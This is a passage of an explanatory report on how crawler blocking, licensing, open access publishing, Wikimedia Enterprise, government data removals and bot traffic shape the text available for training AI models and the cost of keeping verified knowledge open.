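Respecting the refusals did not lower the model's average score. But models this small are close to guessing on several of the tests, so the tests can't reveal much loss. Winogrande offers two choices, so guessing scores 50. With Winogrande excluded, the average is 41.4 with all sites and 41.1 without those that refuse, a difference that is still tiny but now favours the full collection. On a separate set of factual questions, the model trained without the refusing sites did noticeably worse with facts from tables and lists, and with false claims designed to mislead it.

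To test specialised knowledge, the researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allowed crawling. They then trained it on another 100 billion tokens, adding back one kind of material at a time from sites that had refused crawling.

| Refused material added back | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Public health and science claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 |
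| Medical | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics and science | 61.6 | 45.6 |

Adding medical pages raised both scores more than the other additions did. This is the main evidence for the view that closing hurts specialised fields more than general knowledge, but it is weak. PubMedQA has at most 1,000 expert-labelled questions, so the gain is at most 16 answers, and in a shorter version of the experiment the medical pages didn't improve that score at all. Adding back mathematics and science left the score on a science test unchanged at 90.0.

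*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) found a similarly small effect in a medical task. A model trained only on the 1,431 permissively licensed articles was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than one trained on all 2,657 articles, whatever their license. The loss could come from having fewer articles or from having different ones.

Copies on other sites help explain why removing publishers had so little effect. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times page. These documents made up 0.354 percent of the full collection and 0.267 percent of the collection without the refusing sites, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained, much of it in republished articles. The model trained without those sites still did slightly worse on 1,000 factual questions drawn from Times articles, getting 27.5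 percent right, compared with 28.9 percent for the model trained on everything.

The experiment also provides little evidence about paywalls. Everything the researchers removed had once been open to a crawler, or it wouldn't have been in the collection. Journals and databases that were never open were missing from both sides of the comparison. New articles may have fewer copies elsewhere than the old ones did, if other publishers are blocking crawlers too.

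### The Norwegian experiment

For smaller languages, publishers' material may be much harder to replace. Norway's National Library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the country's newspapers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters, trained using that archive with rightsholders' consent. The basic training collection of 40 billion words included web pages, open government reports and some text in English and other Scandinavian languages. The extended collection added publishers' books and newspapers, bringing the total to 82 billion words.

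Given the same amount of training, the model whose data included publishers' material scored 6.7 percent higher on average across 28 Norwegian tasks than the one without it. Training the basic model further on newspapers alone raised its average score by 6.4 percent, and non-fiction books alone raised it by 3.2 percent. Fiction lowered the average by 1.4 percent but made the model's writing more varied. Some of the newspapers' benefit may have come from the extra training itself, though the fiction model had just as much and its score fell.

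The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. They couldn't tell whether a model trained on enough text in any language gains little from more Norwegian text, or whether Mistral's undisclosed training data already contained similar books and newspapers. If it did, the comparison understates the value of those sources.

Their results also made some material less open. Once some rightsholders learned how useful the material was, they demanded a new interpretation of the agreements under which the library had planned to share its basic collection. The researchers had to remove about a billion words of newspaper text before releasing any models, but the released models performed about as well as the originals.

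### Who can afford what has closed?

*Web Data Diminishes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the fear that only wealthy developers will be able to afford timely, high-quality web data. Recent spending makes this plausible. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million over five years for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, to build fully open models for science. That is about $30 million a year for the whole project, while Meta may be paying up to $50 million a year for articles from one publisher, News Corp.

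The same difference exists with books. Books3, a collection of pirated books, was freely available to researchers until hosts took it down after copyright complaints. *Stacked from One* (2026) found that models trained without it were worse at predicting text. A large company can buy and scan second-hand books instead, but a million of them would cost about $10 million, not including the scanning.

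Universities have other ways to get training text. Norwegian universities got theirs through a library with a legal right to a copy of everything published in the country. Others use openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports a test of one such collection using models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models trained on it did better than those trained on any earlier openly licensed collection, and nearly as well as those trained on OSCAR, a collection taken from the general web. A small team can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, and so indirectly gain some of what the stronger model's owner paid for. The largest AI companies' terms forbid using their models' output to build competitors, but these terms are hard to enforce.

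Some developers who publish their models' parameters, known as open-weight developers, can afford to pay for training text. Meta, which has released many such models, can afford licences that no university could. But a licence to train on a newspaper doesn't usually include the right to publish its text, so outsiders may be able to download the model but not inspect what it was trained on.

### Expert knowledge that nobody publishes

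AI companies now also pay specialists to write training material that never appears anywhere else. Doctors, lawyers and physicists write hard questions, model answers and marking guides, usually under confidentiality agreements. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to help train its AI to build financial models. The same month Mercor, which recruits such experts for AI developers, said it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day.

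At that rate, Mercor alone would pay about $550 million a year, more than the roughly $320 million in known yearly licensing payments to publishers and platforms. The comparison is rough, since many licences are secret and some of Mercor's experts grade answers instead of writing them. But it suggests that developers value newly commissioned work at least as highly as archives.

This shuts readers out more completely than a paywall does. Anyone who pays can read a subscription journal, and other specialists can point out its mistakes, but only people inside the company can read a marking guide by a kidney specialist. Patients may benefit from the guide through an assistant's answers, but they can't look up where the advice came from. It is unknown whether this work also takes experts away from writing for the public. Much of it may be material they would never have published.

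### Subjects in which a computer can check the answer

In mathematics and programming, developers can produce useful training material without new human text:

1. A person or a model writes a problem, such as a program to sort a list.
2. The model attempts it many times.
3. A computer checks each attempt, for example by running the program or verifying the proof.
4. Training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely.

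The check rejects wrong answers, however fluent, so errors don't pile up as they do in model collapse. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent, without human-written solutions at that stage. The model had already been trained on an enormous amount of web text, so the method reduced the need for more text but didn't remove it.

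No such check exists for most of history or local news, where somebody has to collect the facts first. Rewriting existing text doesn't help either, because a tutorial, a table and a quiz based on one council report all contain the same facts. Law falls in between, because a computer can confirm that a cited case exists but not that a judge would accept the argument built on it. If publishers keep restricting access, I expect models to keep improving at mathematics while their knowledge of recent local events increasingly depends on licences. Nobody has yet tested this by removing the same share of text from each subject and comparing the losses.

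### Languages and communities

Open crawls cover languages very unevenly. English accounts for more than 40 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, while Hindi, with some 600 million speakers, accounts for about 0.2 percent. AI companies don't publish the languages of the text they license, so outsiders can't calculate the same shares for licensed collections. The known news deals include newspapers in French, German, Spanish and Portuguese, mostly from large publishers in large markets. Licensing therefore probably adds the most text in languages the open web already covers best, though this is unproven.

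So far, sites blocking AI crawlers and the spread of machine-written text have both affected English more than other languages. The Swiss developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open model, removed pages from sites that currently block AI crawlers, even if the sites had allowed crawling when the pages were collected. They lost more text in English than in their multilingual collection. Visokay and colleagues found that machine text had also spread faster on English pages. But English still has plenty of usable text, and even a little bad machine text can do serious harm in a small language. In 2025 the Wikimedia movement decided to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia at its administrator's request, after people who didn't speak the language had filled it with poor machine translations. Wikipedia is one of the main sources models learn small languages from, so bad translations there can make later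 models translate worse.

Some communities withhold material for reasons largely unrelated to money. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of labelled speech in 2018 and used it to build its own speech recognition. It declined to give the recordings to large technology companies, and its licence requires any use to benefit Māori. In a survey of training data, this would appear as a gap in coverage, although the speakers chose it. But they control only their own recordings. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper, released in 2022, on more than 1,300 hours of web audio that it had labelled as Māori.

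## Which verified knowledge stays open, and who pays for it?

About half of the research papers published in 2025 are free to read, compared with 30 percent of those published in 2014. The free share kept growing after ChatGPT's release, which is the strongest evidence that verified knowledge is not generally moving behind barriers.

The newest figures are in the *OA Dashboard* from STM, a trade association of academic publishers, which counted 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2025. Publishers made the final version of 44 percent of them free immediately, which is called gold open access. Another 3 percent were green, meaning that a free copy, often the author's accepted manuscript, was in a repository such as a university's online archive. A further 3 percent were bronze, meaning that they were free on the publisher's site but without a clear open licence or only for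 a limited time. The 2025 green share will probably rise, because many publishers make authors wait months before posting a manuscript. *Open Access Trends in Scholarly Publishing 2015–2024* gives such delays as the likely reason for a dip in its green figures for 2024.

Open access growth has slowed since 2021, but AI is probably not the reason. STM's *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures* points instead to the rapid growth of research in countries such as China and India, where subscription-only publishing is still common.

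Libraries also have more papers to pay for, even though a larger share is now free. According to STM's *Uptake of Open Access (OA)*, researchers published so many more papers overall that the number of subscription-only papers grew by 18 percent between 2014 and 2024, even as their share fell from 70 to 54 percent.

### Who pays when readers don't

| Route | Who pays | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Author fee | The author, usually from a grant or through an employer | Some authors can't afford it |
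| Transformative agreement | A library, in one contract for reading and publishing | Covers only authors at institutions that have signed |
| Subscribe to open | Libraries that keep subscribing | The paywall returns if too few renew |
| Diamond | A university, learned society or government | The sponsor may withdraw |
| Repository | The repository's host, while subscriptions fund the journal | Publishers may impose a delay |

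Transformative agreements opened more than 338,000 papers in 2025, but they help some countries much more than others. The *Hybrid Open Access Dashboard*, from the German university library SUB Göttingen, covers 13,019 journals that are in such agreements and mix free and paid articles. In 2024, 56 percent of these journals' papers by lead authors in Germany were free, compared with 19 percent worldwide.

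Under the "subscribe to open" model, a publisher asks its existing subscribers to renew. If enough do, it makes that year's volume free to everyone; otherwise, the volume stays behind the paywall. Annual Reviews, a non-profit publisher of survey articles, began testing this in 2020 and extended it to all its journals in 2023. A library that expects the others to renew could save money by cancelling, but if too many cancel, those libraries lose access.

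### Author fees move the barrier to writers

Stefanie Haustein and colleagues estimated that six large publishers received about $2.5 billion in open-access fees in 2023, almost three times as much as in 2019. Nature charges more than $12,000 to make an article open access. Many publishers waive their fees for authors in the poorest countries, but authors in middle-income countries such as Brazil and South Africa often don't qualify. A biologist in São Paulo can read every paper in a fully open-access journal but may not be able to afford to publish there.

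STM reports that gold open access was an option for 84 percent of papers in 2025, but only 44 percent were published that way. Authors turned it down for almost half of the eligible papers. Cost is a likely reason, though some of these authors may have posted a manuscript instead, and others may not have cared whether their paper was open.

Publishing fees can also weaken peer review, since a journal that earns money from each article it publishes has a reason to accept more of them. Wiley bought the fee-charging publisher Hindawi in 2021 and later retracted more than 11,000 Hindawi papers. Peer review had failed for these free-to-read papers, many of which were linked to companies that sell fake research.

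Funders can require free access without requiring a fee. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research, used to let papers stay closed for up to 12 months. Manuscripts accepted by a journal on or after 1 July 2025 must be free in the government's PubMed Central archive on the day of publication. Authors don't have to pay for gold access, but some publishers also charge them to post the manuscript immediately. The American Chemical Society, for instance, introduced a $2,500 charge for this in 2023.

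Publishers argue that libraries will cancel subscriptions if every manuscript is free immediately. Libraries have kept buying physics journals even though physicists have posted free copies of their papers since the early 1990s, which offers some reassurance. But a library short of money may decide that free manuscripts are good enough, even though they may lack later corrections.

### Wikipedia charges for delivery

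Wikipedia is free to read, but the Wikimedia Foundation charges heavy commercial users for fast, reliable delivery of its content through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity have joined Amazon, Google and Meta as partners. Customers get service guarantees and can download a snapshot of the whole encyclopaedia, request individual articles or receive edits as they happen. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise financial report fiscal year 2024 2025* reports that the service also supplies tables and citations in machine-readable form, along with scores that flag articles with missing or unreliable references.

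Wikimedia Enterprise earned $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, up from $3.4 million the year before, and made a profit of $3.9 million. It had 13 commercial customers, some of them on trial or paying in kind. Its revenue was only 4 percent of the Wikimedia Foundation's total. In the year to June 2024, the foundation received $168 million in contributions, about 50 times what Enterprise earned that year.

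Google alone reportedly pays Reddit about seven times what Wikimedia Enterprise, Wikipedia's paid data service, earns, probably because Reddit can refuse access and Wikipedia can't. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy the text, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. The Wikimedia Foundation can't revoke that licence for existing articles. If it tried to charge readers, volunteers could copy the encyclopaedia and continue it elsewhere. Some Spanish-speaking editors did this in 2002 because they feared advertising.

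The foundation also caps what it earns from companies through Enterprise at 30 percent of its annual revenue, so that most of its money continues to come from small donors. If other income stayed at its 2024–25 level, Enterprise revenue could reach about $85 million, ten times its current size, before hitting the cap.

Donations to Wikipedia depend partly on people visiting the site and seeing its appeals, so they could fall if people read AI answers instead. There was no sign of this in 2024–25, when the Wikimedia Foundation had record revenue, according to *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025). *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a December 2026 appeal to British readers annoyed people who thought an organisation with $328 million in assets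 shouldn't need their money. Reserves would cover a bad year or two, but they can't replace donations permanently.

The Wikimedia Foundation is now asking a court to make chatbots give credit. In October, it submitted a brief in the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft (Wright, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*). The foundation accepts that training on copied pages is fair use but argues that a chatbot fetching a page to answer a question must follow the page's licence. The judge had not accepted the brief as of early November (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). Credit would tell people where an answer came from, but it might bring few of them to Wikipedia, since people rarely click on the sources that AI answers cite.

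### Open text for training models

Developers who can't afford licences can train on several large public collections. Common Corpus, which the French company Pleias first released in 2024, contains about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, including books, newspapers, government documents, code and research papers. The Common Pile, which did well in the small-model tests described earlier, holds eight terabytes from 30 sources. In 2025, Harvard's library released 983,000 digitised books, or 242 billion tokens, as part of a wider project with funding from Microsoft and OpenAI.

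Common Corpus is about an eighth the size of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3.1. The age of the book collections is a more serious limit. By 2026, American copyright had expired on books published up to 1930, so most of Harvard's books predate antibiotics. Scanning also introduces errors, particularly in old newspapers with poor print. A model can learn a great deal about language and history from these collections, but a developer needs other sources for current medicine or law.

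Even books that are out of copyright may not be open in practice. Noroozian and colleagues cite research showing that companies handle large amounts of digitised public-domain literature and claim exclusive rights to use it for AI training. For example, a contract can keep the only good scan of an 1890 novel private, even though anyone may copy the novel's words.

### What governments publish, and what they remove

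Governments and public bodies pay for much of the verified knowledge that anyone can read, and their websites contain relatively little machine-generated text. Some of this knowledge is becoming easier to get. Since June 2024, European Union law has required public bodies to provide certain valuable data free, including weather observations, maps and official statistics. In October 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts opened its full catalogue of real-time forecasts, but it still charges to deliver large volumes, much as Wikimedia Enterprise does.

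Court records are only partly open. In the United States, judges' opinions are free, but PACER, the federal system for other filings, charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents. It waives the bill for anyone who owes $30 or less in a quarter, so a tenant looking up one case will probably pay nothing. A researcher studying 10,000 eviction appeals could owe thousands of dollars. The non-profit Free Law Project reduces the cost by republishing documents its users have bought.

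Public funding protects knowledge from falling advertising income but leaves it vulnerable to political decisions. In early 2025, American agencies took down more than 8,000 web pages, including health pages that a judge soon ordered them to restore. That summer, the government's national climate assessments disappeared from their website, and in September the Department of Agriculture ended its annual report on hunger. A government shutdown also prevented the collection of household data for October 2025, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. Neither AI nor paywalls caused these losses, and even people willing to pay couldn't get the missing statistics.

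In July 2025, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion in funding for American public broadcasting, and the corporation that distributed it began to close. Small rural stations relied on that money most. The BBC began charging frequent American readers of its website in June 2025. British households pay for the BBC through a licence fee, so charging foreigners may help keep the website free in Britain, but Americans have lost some free access to verified news.

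### What crawlers cost open collections

Whoever runs a free collection has to pay to serve every visitor, including bots that copy it in bulk. Bots generate 65 percent of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic but only about 35 percent of its page views, according to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. Per page view, bots therefore generate more than three times as much expensive traffic as people. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps on servers near them, while bots request obscure pages that have to come from its main data centres. Most of this copying is unnecessary because, as the programmer Willison (2025) points out, Wikipedia already offers its contents as bulk downloads.

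*The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports a survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories. Over 90 percent of the 66 repositories that replied had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory. Some slowed down and others went offline.

Museums, libraries and archives describe the same problem. Weinberg (2025) surveyed them through professional mailing lists for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*. NISO's *AI Training Bots and Cultural Heritage* (2025) reports that 39 of the 43 institutions that replied had seen traffic grow, and 27 of those 39 had identified AI bots as the cause. Many hadn't noticed the bots until their servers failed. Institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to answer either survey, so neither can show how common the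 problem is.

Defences against AI bots make open collections less open. Some repositories have blocked all machine access, which COAR (2025) warns also keeps out scholarly indexes and aggregators. UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* explains that people mostly find papers through such services, so a thesis in a blocked repository may be free to read but very hard to find. Duke University's libraries tested Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before a page loads. Readers wait only a moment and crawlers have to do a lot of computing, but Anubis can also stop harmless bots and people with old browsers. A login would keep out more crawlers, but casual readers might not bother to register. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that Wikimedia slows down certain scrapers. Goldenberg-Hart's *Dealing with AI Bots* reports that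 COAR's guidance concludes there is no "silver bullet".

### Four ways to pay for openness

**Collective licensing**, in which AI companies pay one organisation for the use of many owners' works, gives small publishers some bargaining power and spares developers thousands of separate negotiations. But it works only where owners have a legal right to sell. Wikipedia's editors have already allowed reuse, public-domain books have no copyright owner, and copyright doesn't cover facts. The scheme also pays a newspaper whether or not its articles are free to read, unless the contract requires free access.

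A **levy** would not require ownership. Many European countries already add a charge to devices that can copy music and films, and distribute the money to artists. An AI levy could go to a fund for local reporting, repositories and volunteer projects. A 1 percent levy would raise $100 million for every $10 billion in AI revenue, 12 times what Enterprise earned in 2024–25. AI companies would pay at first and probably pass some of the cost on to customers. The main objection is that somebody has to choose who gets the money, and a government could exclude a newspaper it dislikes. An independent board with fixed rules would reduce that risk, though politicians could still cut the levy.

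A **secondary publication right** lets researchers post their accepted manuscripts even if their publishing contract forbids it. Germany has had one since 2014 for journal articles from research that was at least half publicly funded. Authors must wait 12 months after publication and can't post for commercial purposes. The Netherlands, France and Austria have similar laws. Universities pay to run the repositories, and publishers bear any loss of subscriptions. Authors pay nothing, but many never use the right because posting a manuscript takes time and brings them little benefit. Wider use would also send more papers to the repositories that crawlers are already overloading.

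**Public funding** is the simplest option for work that has few paying customers, such as weather records or coverage of a small town's council. Taxpayers pay once and everyone can read the result. The main danger is that a government can remove information it has funded, as the American removals show. Independent copies are a partial remedy, because they preserve what an agency has already published but can't continue a survey it has stopped.

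### Peyronnet's seven mechanisms

Peyronnet proposes seven ways to keep the crawlable web from shrinking.

| Mechanism | How it works | Who bears the cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral floor | An engine guarantees sources a minimum flow of visits | The engine | Rivals can keep more users by refusing |
| Teaser answer | An engine answers the question but leaves the full data on the source's page | The engine and hurried users | Users may switch to fuller answers |
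| Paid crawling | The publisher sets a price per fetch | AI companies | A price doesn't distinguish good pages from bad |
| Flow-indexed licence | Payment rises with the amount of new content | AI companies | Publishers can produce filler cheaply |
| Attribution payments | Each answer divides a small payment among its sources | AI companies | Copies share the money with the original |
| Collective bargaining | Publishers negotiate, and can withdraw, together | AI companies | Members may make separate deals |
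| Enforceable usage signal | A site's machine-readable terms have legal force | Regulators, and AI companies where a site charges | It needs new law and policing |

Attribution payments can reward a rewritten story as much as the original, though they sound the fairest because they aim to pay each source for what it adds. Peyronnet suggests using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the sources in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the answer. Suppose a local paper reveals that a school will close, and two other sites rewrite the story. Any of the three pages can answer the question, so only the first one added improves the answer. Each page comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each receives a third of the payment, even though only the paper did the reporting. With nine rewrites, the paper would get a tenth. As AI makes rewriting cheaper,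 the method will underpay original reporting unless the engine can identify who published first.

A flow-indexed licence, which pays a publisher for new articles, has a similar weakness. It funds what needs funding in Peyronnet's model, since old articles already exist and new ones have to be paid for. But a publisher can use a language model to produce more articles, so the buyer would have to check their quality as well as count them.

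The engines could start sending more readers to sources now, without anyone's permission. Peyronnet's analysis of competition suggests they might not, because an engine that does so alone loses out to its rivals. Payments don't solve this, because each engine still gains by keeping more of the value that the others preserve. Peyronnet therefore recommends combining payments with a shared limit on how much value engines keep. An enforceable usage signal would also let publishers admit crawlers on stated conditions, instead of having to let them in free or shut them out. Making it cheaper to block crawlers without such a signal would lead more publishers to leave.

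None of the seven mechanisms would stop a newspaper from charging its human readers.

### What nobody has measured

Noroozian and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised. The participants included people from the Wikimedia Foundation, Mozilla and Creative Commons Italy. No listed author is from the companies behind the largest chatbots, although those companies hold much of the missing data.

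The paper's first open question is whether the public commons will run short of new contributions as people get answers from closed chatbots. Public counts show how far the number of questions on Stack Overflow has fallen. Only the chatbot companies can see how many of the missing questions people now ask chatbots privately, and how many of the solutions would have been new to everyone else.

The second question is how often closing the open web to AI crawlers also shuts out archives and academic projects. Researchers have counted blocks on AI crawlers in detail, but they know much less about this side effect. A repository can report that it blocked a million requests without knowing how many came from a scholarly index.

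The third question is about consent. Noroozian and colleagues note that Creative Commons licences were designed to spread work and don't let authors choose between purposes such as search and AI training. Robots.txt files show site owners' preferences, but a forum's owner may want to sell posts whose writers would object, or to block crawlers that the writers would welcome. Researchers could survey contributors to learn what they want.

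It is unclear how AI-generated text will affect open collections. Detectors can estimate how much of it a collection contains, but for a small encyclopaedia, the time volunteers spend checking it matters more. If a minority-language Wikipedia has three editors, checking 50 plausible but false articles could take all their time. No one regularly counts the hours editors spend on this work.

The last question is who should pay to provide data for AI. Setting a levy or fee to cover the damage would require an estimate of it in money, but the surveys of repositories and museums count only outages and rising traffic. According to Wikimedia's accounts, hosting Enterprise cost $478,000 in 2024–25, about 6 percent of what its customers paid. If that is typical, computing is a small part of the cost of keeping knowledge open, and most of the cost is in writing and checking, which Wikipedia's volunteers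 do unpaid.
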